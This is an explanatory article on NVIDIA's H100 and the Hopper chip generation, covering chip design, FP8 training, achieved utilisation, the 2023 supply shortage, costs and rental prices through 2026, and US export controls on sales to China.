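# NVIDIA's H100 and the Hopper generation of AI chips

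## What is the H100, and what made it fast at training language models?

The H100 is a data-centre processor that the American chip designer NVIDIA announced in March 2022. It is part of the Hopper generation and succeeded the A100, released in 2020. AI companies trained and ran many of the large language models of 2023 to 2025 on H100s, and demand exceeded supply for much of that time. The US government restricted exports of the chip to China. Analysts began using the H100 as a unit for measuring the world's AI computing power. NVIDIA has since released newer generations, starting with Blackwell.

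The H100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU). An ordinary processor has a few powerful cores that work through varied instructions very quickly, while a GPU has thousands of simpler units that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but the H100 can do little of that work. NVIDIA (2022) notes in its launch post that only two of the chip's 66 processor clusters can still run graphics code, and the chip has no display connector.

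Language models suit this design because most of their work is matrix multiplication. A model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, and each layer multiplies that list by large grids of learned numbers, called weights. Each number in the result is a sum of products that doesn't depend on the other sums, so thousands of units can share the work. Applying one weight to one token takes a multiplication and an addition. Training also involves working out how each weight should change, which takes about four more operations, so the usual estimate is six operations per weight per token. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling AI hardware, applies this estimate to Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and gets 5.88 × 10²³ operations. A single H100 running at its peak 16-bit speed would take about 19 years to perform them.

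### From the A100 to the H100

The table compares the two chips in their SXM version, the module that server makers usually mount eight to a machine. The H100's speeds, memory and power come from NVIDIA's final specifications, and the A100's come from NVIDIA's (2021) data sheet for the 80 GB model. Transistor counts and chip areas come from the launch post. Speeds are in teraFLOP/s, or trillions of operations on fractional numbers per second.

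| | A100 | H100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 54.2 billion | 80 billion | 1.5 |
| Chip area | 826 mm² | 814 mm² | 1.0 |
| Peak 16-bit speed | 312 teraFLOP/s | 989 teraFLOP/s | 3.2 |
| Peak 8-bit floating-point speed | none | 1,979 teraFLOP/s | 6.3 (against the A100's 16-bit speed) |
| Memory | 80 GB | 80 GB | 1.0 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.04 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 1.6 |
| Maximum power | 400 W | 700 W | 1.75 |

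These are dense speeds, meaning they exclude sparsity, a feature that skips weights developers have set to zero in a regular pattern. NVIDIA advertises double these speeds (3,958 teraFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic) by counting sparsity, but the feature only speeds up models that have such a pattern.

TSMC made the H100 on a finer process than its predecessor, the A100, and fitted about 50% more transistors into slightly less area. The H100 draws 75% more power, but does about 1.8 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per watt. It uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), with five stacks of memory chips beside the processor on a shared base. TSMC assembles them using a method called CoWoS.

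At launch, NVIDIA put the H100's peak speed at about six times the A100's and attributed the gain to four factors. The H100 has 132 streaming multiprocessors (the blocks into which a GPU divides its arithmetic units), 22% more than the A100's 108. The Tensor Cores inside them, the circuits that multiply matrices, do twice as many operations per clock cycle. Switching from 16-bit numbers to FP8, a new 8-bit format, doubles the rate again, and the clock runs about 1.3 times as fast. The combined gain is 1.22 × 2 × 2 × 1.3 = 6.3, which matches the final specifications. Only software that uses FP8 gets the full gain. In 16-bit arithmetic, the H100 is 3.2 times as fast as the A100. The gain is also 3.2 when both chips use 8-bit numbers, because the A100 could already do 8-bit integer arithmetic at 624 trillion operations per second.

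The same post's claims of "up to 9x" faster training and "up to 30x" faster inference (running a finished model) are projections for whole clusters on favourable workloads. A later NVIDIA data sheet, in a copy hosted by the hardware dealer Foxway, shows a 4x speedup for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020. The 9x figure is for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the weights and the GPUs exchange a lot of data. H100s alone reach 5x on it, and the rest comes from an additional switching system that was not yet available at launch. The 30x figure is for a 530-billion-parameter chatbot that reads 128 tokens and writes 20. NVIDIA's notes to its launch chart list 60 simultaneous requests for the H100 cluster and 4 for the A100 cluster, with a one-second limit, and the H100s also had a newer network. For ordinary training, the GPT-3 figure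 is the useful one, and it falls within the expected range of 3.2 to 6.3.

### Eight-bit numbers and the Transformer Engine

A computer stores a fractional number much as a scientist writes one, with a sign, some significant digits (the mantissa) and a power of two (the exponent). Eight bits leave little room for either. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more mantissa bits give finer steps. Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022), in *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*, a joint proposal from NVIDIA, Arm and Intel, therefore defined two formats, and Hopper supports both:

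- E4M3 has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits. Its largest value is 448 and its smallest above zero is 2⁻⁹, about 0.00195. Under the usual conventions it would have stopped at 240; the designers gave up the codes for infinity and most of those for "not a number" to extend it.
- E5M2 has 5 exponent bits and 2 mantissa bits. It runs from 2⁻¹⁶, about 0.000015, up to 57,344, in coarser steps.

Developers usually store weights and activations (the values passed from layer to layer) in E4M3. Gradients, which are used to adjust the weights, vary more in size and need less precision, so they go into E5M2.

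Range is still a problem. If the largest value in a tensor (an array of numbers such as a weight matrix) is 0.002, plain E4M3 rounds everything below about 0.001 to zero and everything above it to 0.00195. The fix is to multiply the whole tensor by 448/0.002, or 224,000, before rounding and divide by the same factor afterwards.

| Original value | E4M3 without scaling | Original × 224,000 | Rounded to E4M3 | Divided by 224,000 |
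|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.00195 | 448 | 448 | 0.002 |
| 0.0007 | 0 | 156.8 | 160 | 0.000714 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 2.24 | 2.25 | 0.00001004 |

Each tensor needs its own factor. As NVIDIA's *Using FP8 and FP4 with Transformer Engine* explains, FP8 has enough range for any one activation or gradient tensor but too little for all of them together. The Transformer Engine, NVIDIA's combination of Tensor Core hardware and a software library, does the bookkeeping. NVIDIA's *FP8 Delayed Scaling* documents one of its recipes, which together with the multiplication itself runs as follows:

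1. The software looks up the largest absolute value that the tensor reached in recent training steps and divides the format's maximum (448 or 57,344) by it. The result is the scaling factor.
2. It multiplies the tensor by that factor and rounds to FP8. Values that still overshoot become the largest representable number.
3. The Tensor Cores multiply the FP8 matrices and add up the products in a wider format, so that the sums keep their accuracy.
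4. The software divides the scaling factors back out, once per sum, which costs little.
5. It records the tensor's actual maximum for use in later steps.

The first step is the weak one, because a sudden jump in the values will exceed the range allowed by a factor based on old data. NVIDIA's *FP8 Current Scaling* describes a simpler recipe that measures the current maximum first, but it reads the tensor from memory twice. In the library, programmers mark the parts of the model that may use FP8 and pick the recipe, although at launch NVIDIA presented the engine as choosing between 8 and 16 bits by itself at every layer.

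In 2022, Micikevicius and colleagues tested whether models could still be trained well with FP8's coarser rounding. They simulated FP8 by rounding the inputs of each matrix multiplication to values it can represent, then computing in 16 bits or more, and left all other training settings unchanged. A GPT-style model with 22 billion parameters reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 7.24, against 7.21 with 16-bit training. At 175 billion parameters, the figures were 6.68 and 6.65, compared three quarters of the way through training because the 16-bit run had not finished. According to the paper, these differences are within the noise between runs. That is fair for any single pair, but all five GPT models did very slightly worse in FP8. The researchers also tested the effect of scaling by converting more of a finished 1.3-billion-parameter model to E4M3.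 Its perplexity rose from 10.19 to 12.59 without individual scaling factors, but only to 10.44 with a factor for each tensor.

Real FP8 training runs since then have mostly worked, though one had to return to 16 bits. *FP8-Flow-MoE* (2025) trained a 16-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens with 256 Hopper GPUs, and the loss curve (prediction error over the course of training) was nearly indistinguishable from the 16-bit one. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes FP8 training of Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model, and credits finer-grained scaling for its stability. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the developers of the open model Apertus switched to FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens, using the current-scaling recipe. Training was stable for another 300 billion tokens, but then the loss climbed and they went back to 16 bits. In later work they reordered the model's normalisation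 layers, which reduced extreme activation values and made FP8 more stable. Other developers have changed the scaling instead. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used a separate scaling factor for each block of weights, and Blackwell chips support block scaling in hardware.

In practice, FP8 speeds up training by much less than the factor of two in the specifications. Apertus processed 26% more tokens per second while FP8 was on, Ling-1T improved its use of the hardware by 15%, and *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) found training up to 22% faster on models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The gains are smaller because FP8 speeds up the matrix multiplications but not much of the other work. If FP8 halved the time spent on matrix multiplications and changed nothing else, a 26% gain would mean that they took up only about two-fifths of the running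 time without it.

### Moving the data

Arithmetic speed grew faster than memory bandwidth from the A100 to the H100, which made it harder to keep the Tensor Cores supplied with data. To help with this, Hopper added the Tensor Memory Accelerator, a unit that copies blocks of data between HBM and the small, fast memory in each multiprocessor. The A100 needed the program's threads to calculate every address and loop through the copy, whereas on the H100 a single thread specifies the block and the accelerator calculates the addresses and copies the data while other threads keep computing.

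The H100 connects to other GPUs through the fourth generation of NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. Each link carries 25 GB/s in each direction, or 50 GB/s in total, so the H100's 18 links carry 900 GB/s. The A100 had 12 links of the same speed, for 600 GB/s. NVIDIA made room for the extra links by halving the number of wire pairs each one needs. The H100's PCIe connection, the usual way of attaching a card to a server, carries 128 GB/s.

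### The H200 and the speed of writing text

The H200, which NVIDIA (2023) announced that November, has more memory and higher memory bandwidth than the H100. It has 141 GB of HBM3e, a newer type of memory, in place of 80 GB, and its bandwidth is 4.8 TB/s, up from 3.35 TB/s. Lenovo Press, the server maker's technical library, lists its dense FP8 speed as 1,979 teraFLOP/s, the same as the H100's. The maximum power is also unchanged, at 700 W.

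That matters most when a model writes text. It produces one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read essentially all the weights from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters occupies 70 GB in FP8, so bandwidth sets a ceiling for a single conversation:

- H100: 3,350 GB/s ÷ 70 GB ≈ 48 tokens per second
- H200: 4,800 GB/s ÷ 70 GB ≈ 69 tokens per second

An H100 takes about 21 milliseconds to read the weights, but at peak speed it would take only 0.07 milliseconds to do the 140 billion operations for one token. Operators therefore serve many conversations together, so that the chip can read the weights once for all of them. On these figures, an H100 would need to serve nearly 300 conversations at once before arithmetic became the limit.

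Memory usually runs out first, because the chip also has to hold working data for every conversation. With 70 GB of weights loaded, an H100 has 10 GB left and an H200 has 71 GB. NVIDIA claims a 1.9-fold gain for the H200 on Llama 2 70B, a model of this size, although bandwidth rose only 1.4-fold. The extra memory helps explain the difference, because the test ran 32 requests at a time on the H200 and 8 on the H100. In 16-bit form, the same model takes 140 GB and, as *MLSYSIM* points out, needs at least two H100s.

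### Peak speed and achieved speed

No real job runs at the chip's peak speed. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) includes measurements of an H100 that work out at about 1,290 teraFLOP/s in FP8, or 65% of the specification. Memory bandwidth was closer to its specification, at 3.13 TB/s, or 93%. A job's utilisation is the share of peak arithmetic speed it achieves, and it depends heavily on software.

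Attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others, is a good example. It consists of two matrix multiplications with a softmax step between them, which requires exponentials. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) reported that FlashAttention-2, the best-known attention program of the time, reached only 35% utilisation on the H100, while well-tuned matrix multiplication reached 80 to 90%. Part of the reason was that the H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit matrix operations per second but only 3.9 trillion exponentials. In a typical case, the exponentials therefore take half as long as the multiplications, even though there are 512 times fewer exponentials than matrix operations.

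FlashAttention-3 hides that time. Some groups of threads only fetch data, through the Tensor Memory Accelerator. The others take turns, so that one group computes its softmax while another uses the Tensor Cores. FlashAttention-3 reached up to 740 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, which is 75% of peak, up from 35% on the same chip. In FP8 it came close to 1,200 teraFLOP/s, about 60% of that format's higher peak. *Sim-FA* (2026) notes that FlashAttention-4 carries the design over to Blackwell.

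A full training run adds the overhead of coordinating thousands of chips. The best public record of one on H100s is *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a model with 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, the weights alone would fill more than ten H100s, so Meta's engineers had to split the model. In the main configuration, they divided each layer's matrices among the 8 GPUs of a server, spread the layers over 16 such groups, and ran 128 copies of this arrangement on different data, for a total of 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 GPUs. The heaviest traffic stayed on NVLink inside the servers because the network between them carried only 400 gigabits (50 GB) per second.

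Each GPU achieved 380 to 430 teraFLOP/s, a utilisation of 38 to 43%. The run used 16-bit arithmetic, so it did not benefit from FP8's theoretical doubling of throughput. Utilisation fell from 43% to 41% when Meta increased the number of GPUs from 8,192 to 16,384, because each copy of the model then processed less data per step.

Hardware also broke. Over 54 days, Meta counted 466 interruptions, 47 of them planned. The other 419 came about once every three hours, and a single failed GPU could force the whole job to restart. By the report's own counts, GPUs and their memory caused 268 of the unplanned interruptions, or 64% (its text gives 58.7%, apparently because of an error in one percentage). If all 16,384 GPUs ran throughout, that is roughly one failure per GPU every nine years. Software handled nearly all the recoveries, and Meta's staff had to intervene substantially only three times.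 The cluster spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training.

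## Why were H100s scarce, who got them, and what did they cost?

Demand for H100s jumped after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and NVIDIA could not keep up in 2023 or early 2024. TSMC could make enough processors but lacked the capacity to package them with their memory. NVIDIA therefore had to choose which customers to serve first, and many AI companies rented H100s from companies that had them.

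### From wafer to server

TSMC makes the H100's processor on silicon wafers at Fab 18 in Tainan, Taiwan, which had spare capacity in 2023. According to *AI Capacity Constraints*, published that July by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, weak PC and phone sales had left the relevant production lines below 70% of capacity. NVIDIA ordered wafers well before it needed them, and TSMC stored them almost finished until it could package the chips.

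Memory was harder to get. The South Korean company SK Hynix made more than 95% of the world's HBM3, the type that most H100s use, and its rival Samsung didn't expect to start shipping it until the second half of the year. The H100 package has six positions for memory stacks, but on the standard 80 GB module only five hold working stacks, of 16 GB each. The sixth holds a blank piece of silicon for structural support, so NVIDIA's specifications list five stacks, although SemiAnalysis counts six.

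CoWoS joins the processor to the memory. Patel, Xie and Wong (2023), in *AI Expansion*, describe the process, which in outline runs as follows:

1. TSMC takes a blank wafer, etches deep holes into it, fills them with copper and adds layers of wiring on top. The result is an interposer, a base that carries signals between chips and has no transistors of its own.
2. Machines place tested processors and memory stacks on the interposer, and an oven melts the solder that connects them. Resin fills the gaps.
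3. TSMC encases the chips in more resin, turns the wafer over and grinds it down to about a tenth of a millimetre, which exposes the copper in the holes.
4. It adds solder bumps to the exposed side, cuts the wafer into separate packages and attaches each one to a substrate that connects it to a circuit board.

Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro then build the finished modules into machines.

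HBM needs a step like this because each stack has a connection 1,024 bits wide, too dense for an ordinary circuit board. Almost every advanced AI chip therefore went through CoWoS. Few other products did, so a slump in phones or PCs freed no capacity. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, blamed the shortage on a sudden threefold rise in demand for CoWoS, according to TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023). In September 2023 he told Nikkei that TSMC could meet about 80% of its customers' needs and that the shortage would last a year and a half, according to AnandTech's *TSMC*. Industry insiders quoted in the Taiwanese press that month similarly put the shortfall at more than 20%, according to TrendForce's *Facing CoWoS Shortage, TSMC’s Taichung Plant Joins Capacity Support* (2023). TSMC had opened a packaging plant in June that was larger than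 all its others combined, but most of it still had no equipment.

In July 2023 SemiAnalysis expected the H100 to stay sold out until the first quarter of 2024 and NVIDIA to raise shipments above 400,000 a quarter. Three weeks later Patel and colleagues expected the shortage to last through the second quarter. Both forecasts look about right. At around $30,000 each, 400,000 H100s would bring in $12 billion a quarter. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue rose from $4.3 billion in February to April 2023 to $14.5 billion in August to October and $18.4 billion in the following quarter. Those totals include networking equipment and other chips, so they support only the rough size of the shipment estimate. Rental prices fell throughout 2024, which suggests that the shortage eased for H100 customers well before Liu's 18 months were up.

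### Who got them

The fullest account of how NVIDIA allocated the chips is *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (Pascal, 2023), an August 2023 blog post that relies heavily on unnamed executives at cloud companies. Pascal guessed that customers wanted about 432,000 H100s, worth some $15 billion. The total counts some chips twice because it includes both the cloud companies and the companies that rent from them. It also seems to include 100,000 for Meta, the higher of two figures in the post. Using the lower figure, 25,000, would reduce the total to 357,000.

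Pascal thought NVIDIA was "to some extent" raising prices until enough buyers dropped out, but that its own preferences ultimately decided who got H100s. NVIDIA gave each customer an allocation and wanted to know who would end up using the chips. A cloud company that asked for 10,000 H100s for a promising start-up might get them on top of its normal allocation. Customers who committed more money up front also got more.

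CoreWeave and Inflection are the best-documented cases. CoreWeave, a young company that specialised in renting out GPUs (a "neocloud"), had H100s online in March 2023, before any of the big clouds. Inflection, an AI start-up, trained a model on 3,500 H100s, and its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, told Pascal that it would have 22,000 running by December. NVIDIA had invested in both companies. Pascal also puts CoreWeave's bookings at 35,000 to 40,000 H100s and Google Cloud's stock at about 25,000, but gives no source for either figure. The post suggests that NVIDIA favoured clouds that, unlike Amazon, Google and Microsoft, were not designing their own AI chips, but labels this as speculation.

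The suggestion fits NVIDIA's interests. If NVIDIA had sold only to the highest bidders, most of the chips would probably have gone to the richest buyers, which were also the companies most likely to replace NVIDIA's chips with their own. By rationing, NVIDIA could build up other customers. But it could also have had ordinary commercial reasons, such as keeping long-term customers who would resent a sudden price rise. The pattern of allocations doesn't show which of these motives it had.

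In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that the US Justice Department had subpoenaed NVIDIA, and that antitrust officials were concerned that the company made it hard to switch suppliers and penalised buyers who did not use its chips exclusively. NVIDIA replied that it had not been subpoenaed and that it "wins on merit".

Rationing probably made the shortage worse. One cloud executive told Pascal that companies were hoarding GPUs because they saw them as a competitive advantage. Delivery was also slow. A start-up that ordered 5,000 H100s could expect the first 2,000 to 4,000 after four or five months and the rest after about six.

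### What an H100 cost to buy and run

NVIDIA's margin on each chip was very large. Analysts at the investment bank Raymond James estimated in 2023 that an H100 cost about $3,320 to make, excluding design costs. Pascal reports market prices of $30,000 to $32,000 for the PCIe card, a slower version that fits an ordinary server. The SXM module was rarely sold on its own. NVIDIA's own eight-GPU server, the DGX H100, cost $460,000, including $100,000 for mandatory support. Other manufacturers charged $360,000 to $380,000 for a server with the same specifications, including support.

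A server priced at $370,000, the middle of that range, costs $46,250 per GPU. Pascal's rough figure for the GPU itself is $35,000, which leaves about $11,000 per GPU for everything else, including processors, memory, storage and networking.

The cost per hour depends mostly on how long the machine stays useful. Four years is 35,040 hours, and six years is 52,560. Pascal puts power and hosting at 10 to 15% of the total cost of running a cluster. The table uses 15% of the four-year total, or $0.23 an hour, for both lifetimes. An owner also pays for hours when nobody is renting the GPU, so the last row spreads the cost over 80% of the hours.

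| Cost per GPU-hour | Four-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $1.32 | $0.88 |
| Power and hosting | $0.23 | $0.23 |
| Total if always rented | $1.55 | $1.11 |
| Total if rented 80% of the time | $1.94 | $1.39 |

These figures leave out interest, which matters because many neoclouds buy with borrowed money. Borrowing the full price at 10% interest would add about $0.53 an hour in the first year.

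### Rental prices from 2023 to 2026

H100 rental prices vary, so the table shows two series from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The contract column gives the middle half of prices for one-year rentals, typically with 25% paid in advance. The composite is an average across the cloud market that gives extra weight to the biggest clouds. SemiAnalysis says those clouds charge more than neoclouds because they mainly serve large enterprises.

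| Period | One-year contract, per hour | Composite, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $2.50–3.10 | $5.78 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $3.34 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |

Both series fell by about 30% during 2024. Supply had caught up, and neoclouds were competing to keep their GPUs rented before newer chips arrived. Demand was still strong. Patel and Nishball (2024) reported in *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* that even Microsoft was spending about $200 million a month at neoclouds, enough to rent roughly 137,000 H100s at then-current contract prices. Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, dates a peak of $8 an hour to late 2024, but SemiAnalysis' composite was below $4 by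 then.

By October 2025 the typical one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour, only 15 cents more than the four-year cost calculated above, which excludes interest. Most people expected the price to keep falling as Blackwell chips, which do the same work more cheaply, became common. Instead it rose by almost 40%, to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) attributes the rise to both demand and supply. AI agents that write software, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, were using far more computing power, as were image and video generators and the growing number of companies running open-weight models (which anyone can download). Meanwhile, memory prices rose sharply and server makers raised prices even more, so some operators delayed or dropped new data centres. By spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some were renewing H100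 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier.

The composite showed none of this and stayed at about $2.80. SemiAnalysis' account of the market offers a likely reason. Most rentals run under private contracts of six months or more, and clouds only occasionally change the prices they post for immediate, on-demand use. A provider typically sets its on-demand price and watches how many of its GPUs are in use. By February 2026 on-demand H100s had sold out, so posted prices were a poor guide to what a new customer would have to pay.

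The same problem explains most of the gap between two figures from mid-October 2026. An index of prices paid in completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour on 16 October, while the median of a sample of 36 on-demand rates advertised by 34 providers that week was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The index covers only neoclouds and gives more weight to large rentals, which tend to come with discounts. The median counts a small company's list price as much as a large one's, even if no customer pays it.

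EconoTimes does not name the index providers, but Silicon Data and Ornn are prominent in this market. Silicon Data (2025) launched a daily H100 index in May 2025, based on 3.5 million prices from rental platforms and adjusted for differences between machines. Crosley quotes it at $3.06 in September 2024 and $2.36 in June 2025. Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, says its index uses only completed transactions, which resembles the method behind the $2.74 figure. In May 2026, Ornn and Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, announced plans for futures based on Ornn's index (Chowdhry, 2026, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*). These would let a company fix the price of computing power months ahead.

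Ornn's rental price for an H100 is volatile. 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that it rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September 2026. The index that EconoTimes quoted in October had reportedly risen 4.6% in 30 days, so it must have been about $2.62 in mid-September. If that index is Ornn's, the rental price fell by about a fifth in nine days.

The latest reading, for 28 November, is an "implied" price of $2.95, up 2.1% in a week, from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). It may not be comparable with the October figures. Signs from the wider market were mixed by then. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply" in the weeks before its publication, though for NVIDIA's advanced chips in general, not specifically the H100.

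### How fast do H100s lose value?

Companies spread the cost of a GPU over the years they expect to use it, and their choice of period affects their reported profits. An H100 that cost $46,250 reduces annual profit by about $11,600 over four years but only $7,700 over six. For an owner of 10,000 H100s, the longer period adds $39 million a year to reported profit without bringing in more money. In 2025 the investor Michael Burry, who bets on share prices falling, accused big technology companies of inflating their earnings by using longer periods. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has defended the chips as durable and in demand with renters, according to 정.

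The 2026 rise in rental prices is evidence against a short useful life for the H100. An H100 costs $0.23 an hour to power and house and rents for more than $2, so it is well worth running. H100s installed in 2023 were still earning that in their third year, and SemiAnalysis reports that some customers have renewed contracts through 2028. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that open-weight models will keep older GPUs useful because the models are cheap to run on rented hardware. Ornn sells GPU price data and benefits from an active market for old chips, but the contract renewals also suggest that older GPUs stay useful.

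An H100 can have a long working life and still lose much of its value. Typical one-year contract prices fell by more than 40% between the second half of 2023 and October 2025, and rose again only because of a shortage that could end. Newer chips also compete with the H100 for electricity. At November prices, a B200, a Blackwell chip, rents for $9.52 an hour and draws about 1,000 watts, compared with $2.95 and 700 watts for an H100. The B200 earns more than twice as much per watt, so an owner who is short of power may do better to replace an H100 even if it still makes money.

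An owner's profit depends heavily on when it bought its GPUs. Suppose a company paid $46,250 per GPU in July 2023 and rented it out on one-year contracts at the middle of SemiAnalysis' range each summer. By July 2026 it would have taken in about $62,000 per GPU, or $56,000 after power and hosting, which would cover the purchase price and leave about $10,000 for interest and profit. That company would not need income from the fifth and sixth years to recover its purchase price. Later buyers missed the high rental prices of 2023 and depend much more on those years. Philpot, writing for the mining-industry site Hashrate Index, calculates that most H100 clusters on newly developed sites make very thin profits even in a sold-out market. Some renters may also have committed to more servers than they need. In early December 2026 brokers said that AI start-ups were quietly trying to offload servers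 they had rented, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

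## Which Hopper chips could be sold to China, and what did the limits achieve?

NVIDIA has needed a licence to sell the H100 to China since 2022, and for most of that time US policy was to refuse one. Three other Hopper chips reached Chinese buyers legally. NVIDIA designed the H800 and the H20 to fit the export rules in force at the time, while the H200 is a standard product that the US government allowed in 2026. By late November 2026 NVIDIA had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China.

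The table's speed and memory figures come from NVIDIA's specifications. The two measures used in the export rules, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, are calculated from them.

| | H100 | H800 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) | 1,979 | 1,979 | 296 | 1,979 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 15,832 | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 19.4 | 2.9 | 19.4 |
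| Memory | 80 GB | 80 GB | 96 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

### From the H800 to the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, issued the original rule in October 2022 to keep China from training large AI systems for weapons and other military uses. A chip needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. NVIDIA responded with the H800, which has NVLink cut to 400 GB/s and very little capacity for the 64-bit arithmetic used in scientific simulations. For AI work, a single H800 computes as fast as an H100.

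BIS decided that such chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and relied on two other measures.

A chip's TPP is its dense speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes, using the number format that gives the highest result. For the H100, 8-bit arithmetic gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 and 16-bit arithmetic gives almost the same, so using longer or shorter numbers doesn't give a chip an advantage in TPP. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres, excluding the memory stacks, which for the H100 is 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4.

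CSET suggests why BIS wanted both. Officials probably worried that Chinese companies would buy weaker chips in larger numbers, which argued for a TPP threshold as low as 1,600. But that alone would have caught discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming cards. Older chips do less arithmetic per square millimetre, so a density test lets them through. For data-centre chips going to China, the rule set two levels of control:

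- A full licence, which BIS would usually refuse, for a TPP of 4,800 or more, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
- An expedited licence, for a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 with a density of 1.6 to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2 to 5.92.

The H800 was now far over the limit. NVIDIA replaced it with the H20, which needed no licence because its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3% below the 2,400 limit and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 limit. The H20 uses the same large processor as the H100 with most of the arithmetic capacity disabled. The unused silicon still counts towards the area, which helps keep the density down.

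The 2023 thresholds ignored memory, and NVIDIA gave the H20 more of it than the H100 has, with higher bandwidth and full-speed NVLink. The H20 is a poor chip for training but a good one for generating text, where memory bandwidth matters more. With a 70-billion-parameter model in FP8, an H20 can generate at most 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 tokens per second for one user, compared with 48 on an H100. It loses that lead when many people use the model at once, because arithmetic becomes its limit at about 37 simultaneous conversations, compared with nearly 300 in theory for an H100. The rule's omission of memory mattered more from late 2024, when developers began releasing models that generate long chains of reasoning before they answer.

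### Licences, a revenue share and the H200

In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or connection speed. NVIDIA had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter. It took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

The ban lasted about three months. In July NVIDIA announced that the US government had promised to grant licences, and in August President Trump confirmed that the company would pay the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China in return. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip, citing security concerns. NVIDIA sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025.

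That December Trump went further and said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which does 6.7 times as much arithmetic as the H20. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) that put this into effect on 15 January replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. It applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, so BIS was now measuring the quantity it had left out in 2023. The H200 fits easily. The TPP ceiling seems to have been set for AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names and which comes to about 20,900. Exporters have to meet several conditions:

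- They must certify that the sales will not delay US orders or divert factory capacity from US customers.
- Shipments of a product to China can be no more than half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent US laboratory has to test samples from each shipment in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.

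TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing, and the government charges a 25% tariff when they arrive. The tariff was probably legally safer than the H20 revenue share, because the US constitution forbids taxes on exports. Oddly, BIS could license H200s for a Tencent data centre in Shenzhen but would normally refuse them for one in Singapore, because it kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities in most other countries.

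### Beijing's limits and the November halt

Washington approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, but few chips were shipped. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the quantity shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China's economic planning agency also had to approve each purchase, and it was holding purchases back.

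ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s that summer, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. US licences allowed each company up to 100,000, but Chinese regulators wanted most of those chips to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them. At the end of August, NVIDIA still forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

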